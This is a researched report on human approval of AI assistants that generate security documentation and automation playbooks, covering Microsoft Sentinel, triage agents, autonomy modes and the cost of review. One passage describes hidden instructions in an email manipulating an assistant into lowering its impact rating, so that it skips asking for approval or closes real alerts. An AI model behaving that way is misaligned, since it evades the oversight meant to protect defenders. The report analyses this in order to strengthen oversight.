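# Human approval of AI assistants that write documentation and build workflows in security products

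## What the assistants produce and where people approve it

Security software companies have added AI assistants to their products. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant produces either a document, such as a summary of an attack, or an automated procedure, such as one that disables a user's account when a warning arrives. Human approval means holding this output back until someone accepts, changes or rejects it. The point where the output waits is called an approval gate, and a system that can't continue past it without a person's decision has a human in the loop. Vendors say these gates keep their customers in control. How effective a gate is depends on what the reviewer can see and how much happens as a result of their approval.

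### The work of a security operations center

Most users of these assistants work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organizations run their own SOC and others hire one as a service. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs. The paper describes analysts who monitor and investigate, engineers who build and maintain the tools, "red team" specialists who look for blind spots in the defenses, and a manager or chief information security officer who oversees them all.

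An alert is a product's notice of possibly harmful activity. Many alerts come from a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects log records from across a network and checks them against rules and a baseline of normal behavior. Analysts investigate one or more alerts in a case, the record that Microsoft calls an incident and many teams call a ticket. Nearly all alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large security operations center, where about one in ten thousand daily alerts was linked to a true attack.

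*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourteen-month study of a university SOC in which two researchers worked regular shifts as analysts. For a typical alert about a suspicious outside address, the analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, traces that machine's network address to a device, and finds the device's owner. Judging the alert takes a small fraction of the time, and much of a shift goes to copying values between browser tabs because each lookup happens in a different system.

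A team can automate some of this with a workflow, a saved sequence of steps started by a trigger such as an alert. Many vendors call it a playbook. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs workflows across several security tools, and its actions can be drastic. The examples in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide for practitioners, include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. The guide warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behavior for an attack and disrupt the organization's own services.

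Building a workflow used to take someone who could program. Every outside system has its own login method and its own format for requests and results. Where no ready-made connector exists, the builder writes the web requests, authentication and error handling by hand. *RSAC 2026*, a practitioner's forum post (Marcel_Graewer, 2026), says that teams usually automate a few obvious tasks, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account, and leave the rest manual because automating it takes too much work for the time it saves. The security company Anvilogic argues in Help Net Security's *Anvilogic’s Blueprints replaces SOAR complexity with natural language security automation* (2026) that SOAR created a new job, the "SOAR engineer". Anvilogic sells an alternative to SOAR, but the government guide also lists several kinds of specialist for the task: security staff to choose what to automate,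 platform engineers to design it, developers to work out the effect on in-house software, and legal or risk experts.

An assistant that writes the code removes the first obstacle. But it also lets people create workflows whose code they may be unable to read, and those same people then have to approve the result.

### From chat assistants to agents

Assistants that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, reached this market in spring 2023. Microsoft (2023) announced Security Copilot on March 28. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Foley's *Microsoft adds a 'Security Copilot' to its AI assistant line-up* (2023) reported that it "looks and works like a chatbot". Google followed in April with a security model called Sec-PaLM. On May 31, SiliconANGLE's *Blink Copilot shows how generative AI can supercharge cloud security operations* (2023) reported that the startup Blink Ops could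 turn a prompt as short as "contain phishing email" into a working procedure. Next came agents, programs that choose each action based on what they have found so far. Microsoft unveiled a set of them for Security Copilot on March 24, 2025, an announcement cited in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025). In February 2026 Microsoft introduced a workflow builder for Sentinel, its SIEM and SOAR product, and Swimlane released agents that write playbooks after what SecurityInfoWatch's *Swimlane Launches AI-Powered SOC Platform to Redefine Security Operations* calls "optional human review". By July the security firm Blackpoint Cyber was selling an agent that contains high-confidence identity threats autonomously, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). In August SentinelOne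 announced agents that investigate alerts and carry out responses, and each customer decides where they act alone and where they stop for sign-off, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026). A setting like this, which determines the actions an assistant may take without asking, is an autonomy mode.

### Documents and workflows

A document has no effect until somebody reads it. The chat assistant in Elastic's security product summarizes alerts and drafts search queries, and its text enters a case when the user selects it and adds it as a comment. Elastic tells users to cross-check the assistant's advice. The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC drafts whole investigation reports, but its tools can only read data, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation without changing any system.

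A bad document does harm when people believe it. One alert in the university SOC concerned a Windows computer that had contacted a harmless service for looking up internet addresses. As background, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware that uses such services. The assistant's draft named that malware as though it were on the computer, while also noting that no matching activity had been found there. The analyst closed the case as benign, but a more trusting analyst might have sent someone to clean an uninfected computer. It is harder to notice the mistake when a draft calls a real attack harmless and the analyst agrees, because nobody acts and the file shows that somebody reviewed the alert. Thurner and colleagues found that their interviewees' worries were shifting from false alarms toward attacks missed through over-reliance.

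In the 108 cases that Banstola and colleagues analyzed, the analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of their closing reports. They kept its verdict in only 67%, so they sometimes reused its text without accepting its conclusion.

A workflow runs each time its trigger occurs, without anyone having to read it, and one approval covers every run. The in-house security team at Elastic sorts tens of thousands of alerts a month through a single workflow, which receives every alert from the detection rules connected to it. For alerts that involve an internet address, the workflow runs up to 16 database queries to check whether the address belongs to the company's known infrastructure. If a query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert without opening a case or having an analyst look at it. At 10,000 alerts a month, a workflow that somebody approved in January will have run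 about 120,000 times by the end of the year.

A flaw in such a workflow repeats every time the workflow runs. One query that Elastic published looks for a low-risk sign-in from the same address during the previous 24 hours. It does not check who signed in, so a colleague's ordinary sign-in from a shared office connection would also satisfy it. That may be a reasonable trade-off for these alerts, but whoever approved the workflow accepted it for all of them, including alerts that nobody had seen yet.

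The two kinds of output can also merge. Alerts that remain after Elastic's queries go to an AI agent, which writes a short assessment whose first line always gives a verdict and a confidence level. If that line contains "false positive" and "high" confidence, the workflow closes the alert. The same text would be a document if an analyst read it, but it works as a command here because a program reads it. Elastic's *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response* promotes such combinations, describing workflows that call agents during a run and agents that start workflows during a chat. Asking whether a person or a program will use the output next helps to tell which kind an approval concerns.

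### From prompt to effect

*Introducing the next generation of SOC automation* (ShiranShuster, 2026), Microsoft's launch post for the Sentinel playbook generator, includes a sample request. The request is for a workflow that takes a user's name from an alert, checks whether the account exists in Entra ID (Microsoft's directory of user accounts), disables it if so, opens a ticket and posts a message to the security team's channel. The table shows the seven stages from that request to a disabled account, based on Microsoft's descriptions and *Automate Your SOC* (Bertram, 2026), an independent tutorial.

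| Stage | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user describes the workflow in plain English | Set limits, such as accounts the workflow must never disable |
| Plan | The generator asks questions and proposes the steps in words | Correct or refuse the plan before any code exists |
| Draft | The generator writes Python code, an explanation and a flow diagram | Read the code and change it |
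| Test | The draft runs on an alert that the user chooses | Approve or refuse the changes it would make, then inspect the result |
| Activation | An authorized user switches on the saved workflow, which starts out disabled, and writes a rule naming the alerts that trigger it | Leave it off, or narrow the rule |
| Run | An alert matches the rule and the code disables the account | Nothing, unless the workflow contains a pause |
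| Record | The results appear in the incident's activity log | Restore the account, then repair the workflow or switch it off |

Nearly all the opportunities to review the output come before the first live alert. They also depend on the reviewer's skill, since the generator does not validate its code automatically and, as Bertram points out, users have to verify it themselves.

Activating a workflow involves two separate decisions. Switching it on accepts its code, while the rule determines how often that code will run and against whom. A rule can select alerts by title, severity or the product that raised them, and it can cover a customer's whole Microsoft environment. Approving the same code after the same review is a much bigger commitment under a broad rule than under a narrow one. Bertram advises starting with one product, one severity level or one test workspace.

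A generated playbook cannot run until an authorized user enables it, so Microsoft's statement that its design ensures "no automated actions are taken without direct customer oversight" is fair up to activation. After that, it is true only in a loose sense. The sample request includes no pause for approval, so the resulting workflow would disable each account without further human review, even if there were hundreds.

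### Disabling an account, with and without a pause

Authoring-time approval covers a workflow before it goes live, while run-time approval covers a single action as the workflow runs. The request in the launch post provides only for authoring-time approval. An older Microsoft tutorial for Sentinel shows how to add run-time approval to much the same task. When an incident suggests that an attacker has taken over an account, the playbook opens a ticket, alerts the security channel, emails the details to two senior administrators with Block and Ignore buttons, and waits for a response. If the administrators choose Block, the playbook disables the user and blocks the IP address at the firewall. If they choose Ignore, it closes both the incident and the ticket, so a mistaken Ignore leaves the account enabled and also ends the investigation.

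Run-time approval adds to authoring-time approval but cannot replace it, because the two approvers know different things. Someone reviewing the workflow in advance can see its logic, and might notice that it makes no exception for the account that runs payroll, but cannot know whether a future alert will be a false alarm. The administrator who receives the email knows which user is involved and can call that user to ask. But the email doesn't show whether the code behind its two buttons works, so the administrator relies on whoever approved the playbook earlier.

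Approval also takes time, during which an intruder keeps the account. SOC staff disagree about whether the delay is worth it. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is the greater risk and that a wrongly locked account is "not a big deal", since an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky. SentinelOne's chief product officer agrees with the first analyst. He told Help Net Security that human response slows at night and on weekends while attacks do not. Although he has a product to sell, the delay he describes is real. The first analyst's argument is convincing for an ordinary employee's account, but much less so for one that a hospital's systems depend on.

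Both forms of approval depend on the person noticing when something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and stops, so someone who stops 15 of 20 faulty drafts has a catch rate of 75%. An approval log is not enough to calculate this rate, because careful and careless approvals look the same in it. Someone has to establish separately which outputs were wrong. Banstola and colleagues did not do this for their 108 cases, and they caution that the analysts were not independent judges of the assistant's accuracy because they had read its reasoning.

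## Deciding which actions need approval

A security team can let an assistant close harmless alerts by itself, require it to ask before disabling an account, and give it no access to the firewall. The team therefore has to choose, for each type of action, between assistance, where the software proposes and a person acts, and autonomy, where the software acts. Approval takes staff time and delays the action. Without it, mistakes that a reviewer would have stopped go through, ranging from trivial errors to ones that could halt a business for a day.

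### Sorting the actions

The need for approval depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action, how many systems it affects, how much harm a delay could do during an attack, and whether anyone would notice a mistake. The table applies these criteria to six common actions.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What it affects | Cost of waiting during an attack | Would anyone notice a mistake? |
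|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a comment to a ticket | Yes | One record | Almost none | Perhaps, if a colleague reads the ticket |
| Close an alert as a false alarm | Yes, by reopening it | One alert | Low | Rarely, because few people look at closed alerts |
| Disable an account | Yes, in minutes | One person, or every system that uses the account | High if an intruder is using it | Quickly, when someone can't sign in |
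| Block an address at the firewall | Yes | Everyone behind the firewall | High | Usually, when a service stops working |
| Erase a laptop | Only from a backup | One device | Low once the laptop is off the network | Quickly |
| Enforce a new sign-in rule | Yes | Possibly the whole company | Usually low | Quickly if it blocks too many people, rarely if it blocks too few |

Vendors tend to stress whether an action can be reversed. Microsoft's documentation for six early Security Copilot agents states that none of them takes an irreversible action. It gives the example of three agents that change the status of alerts or incidents, which is easy to reverse. That is accurate, but somebody has to know that the status is wrong before they can change it back. An employee who loses access to an account calls the help desk the same morning, but nobody complains when an assistant closes a real attack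 as a false alarm. By the time somebody reopens the alert, the damage may be permanent.

A team can also split a response into parts. Taking a suspicious laptop off the network is urgent and easy to reverse, while erasing it is neither. The assistant can disconnect the laptop immediately and leave erasing it to a person, who then has hours to decide.

### How products offer the choice

Axonius, whose product keeps an inventory of a company's devices, accounts and software, announced a set of agents called AI Workforce in October 2026. Each "Virtual Worker" has one goal, such as sorting security weaknesses by urgency. Help Net Security's *Axonius AI Workforce pairs asset intelligence with automated action* describes three autonomy modes. In "Off" mode, the worker still runs but always stops for human approval. In "Shadow" mode, it previews what it would do, and in "Live" mode, it carries out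 the action within set limits. Axonius tags each job with a recommended starting mode.

The product sorts actions as well as jobs. Outbound messages and changes to connected systems wait for approval, while routine work such as building dashboards and labeling assets runs without review. Help Net Security does not explain how the two schemes combine. Before switching anything to Live mode, a buyer needs to know whether it removes the approval step for sensitive actions or keeps that step and speeds up only the rest.

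The routine category is also worth rechecking, because a program may act on an asset label. If a company has a workflow that isolates any machine labeled "unmanaged", an unreviewed label is enough to disconnect a machine from the network.

Microsoft builds more of the choice about which actions need approval into each agent. Its Security Alert Triage Agent runs whenever a supported alert appears. The agent closes alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious. Microsoft offers this for emails that employees report as suspicious and, in preview, for dozens of cloud alerts and three kinds of identity alert. Customers choose during setup which alert types the agent handles.

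The agent finishes the job alone in the case where a mistake is hardest to see. Its list of cloud alerts includes signs of a reverse shell, a connection that lets an intruder type commands on a company's machine. Closing that alert is the same action in the product as closing a complaint about junk mail, but closing it by mistake could do far more harm.

Conditional Access is Microsoft's system of rules about who may sign in, from which devices and with what proof of identity. The Conditional Access optimization agent checks every day for new users and applications that no rule covers, and recommends a fix. According to Microsoft, it does not change existing rules until an administrator explicitly approves. It can create new rules without approval, but only in report-only mode, which records what a rule would have done to each sign-in without enforcing it. Customers can choose to require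 approval for creating these report-only rules too.

Some vendors decide in advance whether certain actions need approval. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft introduced Perception, a platform whose agents simulate attacks, investigate suspicious activity and help fix weaknesses. Customers decide which actions need approval and can set conditions under which playbooks start automatically, but teams must approve high-impact actions, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026). Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), an announcement from the same day, describes vulnerability shielding, a feature now in preview that temporarily protects systems with unpatched flaws and autonomously applies controls during an active attack. The feature is on by default, so it will act autonomously for customers who never open the settings.

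Cisco gives the strictest guidance. In *Limitations and considerations*, which covers a set of agents that work with its firewalls, Cisco tells customers to always review and validate AI-generated remediation before deploying it. This is reasonable because one bad firewall rule can cut off everyone behind the firewall.

Something other than the assistant has to enforce the customer's list of actions that need approval. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report calls over-reliance on human-in-the-loop review "a systemic risk" because attackers can often manipulate the system that decides when to ask a person. Suppose an assistant requests approval only when it rates its own action as high-impact. An attacker who hides instructions in an email that the assistant reads might be able to lower that rating and prevent the request.

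Permissions are harder to get around. The triage agent needs permission to read security data and manage alerts. If the customer grants nothing more, the agent can't disable an account, whatever it concludes. A manipulated agent could still close alerts that should stay open.

### The arguments for and against autonomy

Vendors make most of the case for more autonomy. Microsoft's *What is agentic AI in cybersecurity?* bases it on the speed of attacks, the volume of alerts, tired analysts and a shortage of staff. Some customers agree. The chief information security officers Thurner and colleagues interviewed called automation essential because of the number of alerts. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated parts of its incident response with a language model. The model's tasks included triaging "impossible traveler" alerts, which are triggered when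 one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

The median time from the discovery of a vulnerability to a working attack has fallen to well below 24 hours, according to the Microsoft report that Mondaq summarizes, while Microsoft says organizations need days or weeks to patch. In autumn 2026, researchers built a working attack on a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within about a day of its disclosure. About 29 million services were still vulnerable nearly two weeks after disclosure, Business Standard reports.

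This is good evidence for protecting unpatched systems automatically, because the human alternative takes days. It has less bearing on whether an analyst should be allowed five minutes to consider disabling an account. That depends on how much an intruder can do in five minutes, or in nine hours if the only approver is asleep.

Alert volume is a better argument for autonomous triage. Microsoft says that in most organizations, more than 90% of the emails employees report are harmless. Microsoft (2026) reports that the agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. This is the vendor's own figure, but a saving of that kind is plausible. Where a team can't get through its queue, nobody may look at an alert if the agent doesn't triage it.

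The shortage of security staff is a weaker argument for reducing human approval than it sounds. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) reports more than four million unfilled cybersecurity jobs. A shortage makes it harder to spare time for review, but it also leaves fewer people to find and fix an unsupervised assistant's mistakes.

The case against comes mainly from researchers and practitioners. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026, and published their study in August 2026. The participants were seven analysts, nine engineers, three red-team specialists and six managers or security chiefs. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, they sketched an ideal workflow that used a language model, then argued against their own design. They also rated five risks chosen by the researchers: invented facts, bias, declining performance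 over time, data leaks and over-reliance.

Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants mostly blamed human factors, including inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and the persuasiveness of wrong answers. Some also said that analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine. One manager said that because the tool works well, somebody skips a review, and then skips it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output.

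The study recorded perceptions and did not measure how often reviewers missed something. All the participants had used language models before, and most worked in Western Europe. The researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list, which may have made it seem more pressing. That alone would not explain why it ranked above the other four.

Over-reliance is an awkward argument against autonomy, however, because an approval gate gives little protection if reviewers approve actions without checking them, and it still delays the team. The finding supports keeping assistants away from dangerous actions, or asking for fewer approvals and reviewing each one more carefully, at least as well as it supports adding gates.

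Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations. Their 2026 survey covers 119 records. They analyzed 87 of these as core studies and sorted them into three classes. In automation, the system runs by itself. In augmentation, the system adds information and a person decides. In collaboration, people and the system adapt to each other, for example when analysts' corrections change how the system ranks later alerts.

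Of the 87 studies reviewed, 55 were on automation, 25 on augmentation and 7 on collaboration. Researchers have therefore studied autonomy a great deal, but mostly on public test data. Only nine of the 87 studies used real SOC alerts or an operational deployment. Three of those nine were collaboration studies, so at most six of the 55 automation studies used either.

The conclusion therefore rests more on a lack of field evidence than on recorded failures, although the survey also notes that researchers seldom publish negative results. The survey's core studies are about screening alerts. It mostly doesn't cover disabling accounts or blocking traffic, so it gives even less support for letting AI take those actions without approval.

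Ndichu and colleagues also propose a test of whether assistance saves time. It divides the time a task takes by hand by the time it takes with the assistant, including waiting for an answer, checking it, switching between tools and doing whatever work remains. In an invented example, a task takes ten minutes by hand. If those four parts take one, four, one and two minutes, the result is 10/8, or 1.25, and the assistant saves time. If checking takes seven minutes instead of four, the result is 10/11 and the analyst would have been faster alone. The test measures only time, so a decision about approval also needs to account for how much harm mistakes would do.

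### What one approval is worth

The value of asking a person to approve one action, compared with letting the assistant go ahead, is roughly:

V = p·d·L − c − w − (1 − p)·f·G

The figures in the table are invented, for a workflow that disables accounts.

| Term | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposed action is wrong | 3% |
| d | Catch rate: the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops | 70% |
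| L | Loss when a wrong action goes ahead | $20,000 |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time | $5 |
| w | Average cost of the delay | $50 |
| f | Share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects | 2% |
| G | Cost of one wrongful rejection | $1,000 |

The reviewer prevents a loss of p·d·L, which is 0.03 × 0.70 × $20,000 = $420. Review costs $5 in staff time, $50 in delay, and 0.97 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $19.40 for the times when the reviewer refuses a correct action and leaves an intruder's account enabled. Subtracting these costs from $420 gives a V of about $346.

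With the other figures fixed, approval is worth its cost if the catch rate exceeds about 12%. It stops being worth it if the average delay costs more than about $396, as it would if one request in ten concerned a real attack and the wait added $4,000 of damage to each of those. A staff shortage matters less in this example, because V would still be about $301 if a review cost $50 instead of $5.

A ticket comment is at the other extreme. If a wrong comment costs $50, review prevents an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.70 × $50, or $1.05, per comment, but costs $5. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $1.50.

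Averages can be misleading here, especially for L. Suppose that 99 accounts in 100 belong to ordinary employees, and that disabling one by mistake costs $200. The hundredth keeps a hospital's systems running, and disabling it costs $2 million. The average loss is about $20,000, so under the formula, every account would need approval. But each approval for an ordinary account prevents about $4 of loss and costs about $74. Nearly all the benefit comes from the hundredth account. A team with these numbers should require approval only for critical accounts, provided it keeps an accurate list of them.

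The formula also shows when autonomous triage makes sense. If one alert in ten thousand is a true attack, as before, and an agent wrongly closes one in twenty of those attacks, about one closure in 200,000 is a mistake. If a review costs $5 and catches 70% of mistakes, and we ignore delay and wrongful rejections, checking every closure is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than about $1.4 million on average. Ndichu and colleagues quote an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach, so more than about 29% of missed attacks would have to lead to a breach of that size. Many teams would probably conclude that the share is lower, since an intruder often sets off other alerts.

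If one in ten reported emails is malicious and the agent again misses one in twenty of those, about one closure in 180 is wrong. Checking closures is then worth the money if a missed email costs more than about $1,300, roughly a thousandth of the earlier figure. A queue in which 10% of the items are attacks is unusually dangerous by the standards of a SOC, so it is a weaker candidate for autonomy than the 90% of harmless items might suggest.

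None of these numbers holds still. The catch rate may fall as approval requests multiply, and few organizations know theirs to begin with.

### Evidence for a freer mode

In the account example, if reviewers catch 70% of the assistant's errors, approval is no longer worthwhile once the assistant's error rate falls below about 0.53%. A team can estimate the error rate by running the assistant in a shadow or report-only mode. The assistant records what it would do, people decide without seeing its answer, and somebody investigates the disagreements.

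Showing that an assistant is reliable enough to act without approval can take hundreds of cases. An assistant that is wrong 3% of the time still has almost a 5% chance of getting 100 actions in a row right. To rule out an error rate of 0.53% with about 95% confidence, a team would need about 560 correct actions in a row. For an action that comes up twice a week, that would take more than five years of shadow running, so the team may have to keep requiring approval.

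For triage, the team needs to know what share of the real attacks the agent closed, not its overall accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 reported emails are harmless, an agent that closed all 1,000 would be right 90% of the time and miss every attack. Vendors' published results seldom help with this. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, states that the phishing agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone, but gives no figure for the attacks that the agent dismissed.

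Microsoft generally advises organizations to start with low-risk uses, let agents act more freely where the risk is lower, and have analysts review high-risk decisions. It also lists signs that an organization is ready for its early stages of automation, such as stable connections between tools and clearly defined processes. These preconditions are sensible, but an organization could meet all of them and still have an assistant that makes too many mistakes. Microsoft's suggested operational metrics include the number of alerts closed automatically and the time taken to resolve incidents, but a team could improve both by dismissing alerts about real attacks.

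Shadow running also can't show everything that breaks when an action takes effect, so a team needs a limited live trial. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes one for new sign-in rules. The agent plans a rollout in five phases, starting with small, low-impact groups and ending with the groups where a mistake would do the most harm. An administrator reviews the plan, can change the groups, and decides when to move to the next phase. If the new rule blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase, the rollout stops and the rule returns to report-only mode.

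The design is good, but the threshold is loose. A rule could wrongly block one in twelve sign-ins and keep running. The threshold also catches only wrongful blocks, because a rule that lets an attacker in doesn't increase the number of blocked sign-ins.

When an action's mistakes stay hidden, the team has to search for them. The triage agent tags every incident it handles, so analysts can find the alerts it closed and recheck a sample. But random checks are slow to find rare errors. If one closed alert in 1,000 hid an attack, an analyst who rechecked 100 would have about a 10% chance of finding one. The team therefore also needs test cases with known answers.

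Good results apply to the environment and model that produced them. Ndichu and colleagues found that models trained in one SOC consistently fail to generalize to others, which is a reason to distrust a vendor's figures from another customer. Participants in the study by Thurner and colleagues said they always use up-to-date models. This may well improve the output, but the old model's test results do not cover the new one. A team that stops requiring approval for an action based on 560 shadow decisions should expect to repeat at least some of them after a model update. It should also decide in advance what would make it require approval again, such as two wrongly disabled accounts in a month.

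## From a prompt to a draft that cannot yet run

Once a team has decided what to automate, an assistant can draft the workflow in a minute or two. A mistake in the draft does little harm until the workflow runs, and a rejected draft is quick to replace, so drafting is a good stage at which to ask for approval. Microsoft's playbook generator for Sentinel requires approval several times, while Google, Splunk and Elastic use fewer approval steps.

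### Permission to build

Sentinel's older playbooks run on Azure Logic Apps, a visual tool for linking services. The generator writes Python code instead. It works inside the Microsoft Defender portal, in an embedded copy of the code editor Visual Studio Code, where the user chats with a coding agent called Cline.

Only people with certain roles can use the generator, but published accounts of those roles differ. At the launch in February 2026, ShiranShuster listed the Microsoft Sentinel Contributor role, which also lets people write automation rules. Bertram's June tutorial adds permissions to manage detection tuning and to read Security Copilot. *Generate playbooks using AI in Microsoft Sentinel* (Babic, 2026), a practitioner's account of testing the generator, lists a dedicated permission to read and write automation playbooks. Bertram and Babic also disagree about whether customers need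 Security Copilot capacity. Bertram says a customer must have Security Copilot enabled with capacity available, although the generator doesn't bill for that capacity, while Babic says no separate license or capacity is necessary.

Microsoft has probably changed the requirements. Administrators should check the current ones in their portal, because these roles determine who can add automated actions to the SOC.

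Microsoft's application card for Sentinel, which describes the product's AI features and their risks, presents the roles as a safeguard against inexperienced users. But having a role shows only that an administrator trusts the user. The card also promotes the generator as "code-free" development that lets more team members contribute, and these may include people who can't read Python.

### Stored connections

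A workflow also needs access to other systems. Sentinel stores a service's web address, login method and credentials in an Integration Profile. If a workflow needs a service that has no profile, the generator prompts the user to create one before it continues.

Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs read and change user accounts. To connect to it, an administrator registers an application in Entra ID, grants it permissions, and copies its client secret, which works like a password, into the profile. These permissions limit what a playbook can do, whatever its code contains, just as permissions limit the triage agent.

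Granting a permission is therefore an approval too, and it can have wider effects than approving a playbook. If an administrator gives a profile the right to disable accounts because one playbook needs it, any later playbook that uses that profile also gets the right, even one meant only to look up phone numbers. Bertram recommends separate profiles for separate systems, and for test and production versions of the same system. A team could also keep a separate profile, with its own registered application, for the few playbooks that change accounts.

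Attackers also have reason to steal profiles. Babic notes that profiles using OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting programs access, depend on client secrets. He would prefer certificates or identities that Microsoft manages. Marcel_Graewer asked in March how Sentinel stores these credentials and how a team can replace them without breaking live playbooks.

In its guidance for a related catalog of ready-made Sentinel integrations, Microsoft advises customers to grant only the permissions needed, replace credentials regularly and test with nonproduction incidents. It also recommends named service accounts or application identities so that the team can audit automated actions. If ten playbooks share one identity, the team may be able to tell from a log that "Sentinel automation" disabled an account, but not which playbook did it or who approved that playbook.

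### Plan mode and Act mode

A new playbook starts in Plan mode, where the generator asks clarifying questions, requests permission to fetch documentation for outside services, and proposes the steps. It writes the code only after the user approves the plan and switches to Act mode.

The plan involves more or less guesswork depending on the prompt. Bertram contrasts "Handle phishing alerts" with a longer prompt that specifies the severity of the alerts, the data to extract, the lookup to make and the contents of the ticket, and forbids the workflow from disabling the account automatically. With the short prompt, the generator has to ask about each of these points or guess, and the reviewer has to notice every guess. A limit stated in the prompt is easier to check because the reviewer knows to look for it in the plan.

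Bertram advises reading the plan like a pull request, a proposed change to software that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. A reviewer would ask whether the workflow uses the right fields from the alert, what it does when an alert lacks information, and whether it will leave enough of a record for an analyst to understand later what happened. Answering most of these questions takes knowledge of the organization more than of Python. An analyst who can't program could still notice a missing exception for a critical account and, at this stage, correct it with one sentence.

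In Act mode, the generator writes tests along with the code, explanation and flow diagram. The tests are useful for finding code that crashes, but they are weaker evidence that the code does the right thing, because the same model wrote both. If the code mixes up the sender and recipient of a phishing email, the tests may contain the same mistake and pass.

During the optional test on a real alert, the generator summarizes its proposed changes and waits for approval. Microsoft's application card describes the test as a way to see what actions the playbook would take, typically on a sanitized incident. Bertram's instructions suggest that the test can also make real changes. He recommends using a low-severity alert or a lab workspace, and sending any tickets to a test queue, because the playbook applies the changes once the user approves them.

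Microsoft's sample request disables an account, so approving the test could lock out a real employee. Refusing avoids this but leaves the most dangerous step untested. If the team has a dummy account, the sensible choice is to test with an alert about that account.

Even a successful test with one alert covers only one path through the code. The sample workflow has to handle an account that exists and one that doesn't. The ticket system might also be offline after the playbook has disabled the account, which would leave an employee locked out with no ticket to explain why.

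### Saving and switching on

Sentinel saves a new playbook in a disabled state, so a second person can review the draft before anyone activates it, but the procedure that Bertram and Babic describe does not require this review. Babic lists a single permission for both generating and deploying playbooks. Someone who holds it along with the Contributor role can write the prompt, approve the plan and the test, activate the playbook and create its rule.

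A company can use roles to split the work. If the people who generate playbooks don't have the Contributor role, a colleague has to write the rule that lets an alert start the playbook. Microsoft's card recommends treating a generated playbook like a new script from a team member, with peer review, a lab test and formal approval. This is good advice, but each customer has to set up and enforce the procedure.

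Approval also lasts indefinitely, because these rules don't support expiration dates. A team that wants to reconsider a playbook after six months needs its own reminder. The rules also don't support priority ordering, so a team can't use rule order to make one playbook check whether an account is critical before another disables it, and should put both steps in the same playbook.

Users can also change the code at any time, through chat or by hand, so the version that runs may differ from the one somebody reviewed. Marcel_Graewer asked how teams should track versions and move playbooks from development through staging to production. Bertram suggests saving the code and its documentation in the company's own repository. This makes changes visible if somebody compares the saved copy with what is running.

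Security providers that manage many customers can distribute some Sentinel content to all of them at once. As of March 2026, they couldn't do this with automation rules that trigger a playbook, according to *What's New in Microsoft Sentinel and XDR* (klianos, 2026). A provider had to create such a rule separately for each customer, which was tedious but prevented one careless approval from reaching every customer at once.

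### Microsoft's claims about the generator

Microsoft writes in the application card that "Human review is mandatory". The software can require somebody to switch the playbook on, but a user can do so without ever opening the code.

The card also relies on review to prevent deliberate misuse, such as someone building a playbook to steal data or cause disruption. Microsoft argues that only trusted users can open the generator and that a review of the visible code would probably expose malicious intent. This defense is reasonable if a colleague does the review, but it fails if the malicious user activates the playbook alone, because the attacker is then also the reviewer. Microsoft also cites an audit trail, which helps mainly with finding that person afterward. In November 2026 it announced automation audit logs, still in preview, for Defender's integrated SOC product.

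Microsoft states that "the majority of requests" produce a workable playbook on the first attempt, but it gives no percentage and doesn't define "workable". It attributes this success to a model "optimized for quick inference", which explains the speed of the answer but is little evidence that it is correct. If a customer generated the 100 playbooks Sentinel allows, 49 would need repair if 51% of first attempts were workable, and five would if 95% were. The larger concern is a playbook that looks workable, runs without an error and disables the wrong account.

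The most relevant part of Microsoft's evaluation used sample requests for tasks such as containing malware, responding to phishing and adding information to logs. Microsoft's staff reviewed the generated playbooks for correctness, readability and safety. They also ran playbooks in lab environments to check, for example, whether one that should quarantine a device isolated it. Running the playbooks is the right kind of test because it shows what the code does. But Microsoft reports neither the number of requests nor the share that failed, so a customer can't use the card to estimate how often a generated playbook is wrong, and therefore can't calculate how much a review is worth.

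The card also lists groundedness, coherence, fluency and similarity among its quality measures. These general measures of generated text may help detect a confusing explanation, but fluent text can accompany code that blocks the wrong address.

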